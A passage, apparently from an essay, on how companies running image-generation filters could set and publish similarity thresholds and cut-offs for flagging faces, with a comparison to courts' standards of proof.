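A company could do the same with faces its generator has invented. It would promise to flag, for example, no more than one invented face in 1,000, and recalculate the similarity threshold whenever it changed the generator, the network or the gallery. Auditors could check that promise more easily than interpret a similarity score of 0.5.

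Applying one fixed threshold to both the spacesuit and the pornographic scene is also a value judgment about their consequences, and one the company hasn't had to defend. US courts offer a compromise by using a few standards of proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates roughly into probabilities of 50% for most civil cases, 75% to 80% for especially weighty ones and 95% for criminal cases. Scholars still disagree about whether the standard should also rise with the seriousness of the charge.

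A filter could have three published cut-offs, for harmless, deceptive and sexual pictures, and record which one it used each time it blocked a picture. The prior odds are harder to audit, especially if they depend on a user's history. For ordinary pictures, the company could base these odds only on facts it can show the user, such as whether the request contained a name, whether the user uploaded an image and whether the user passed a selfie check.
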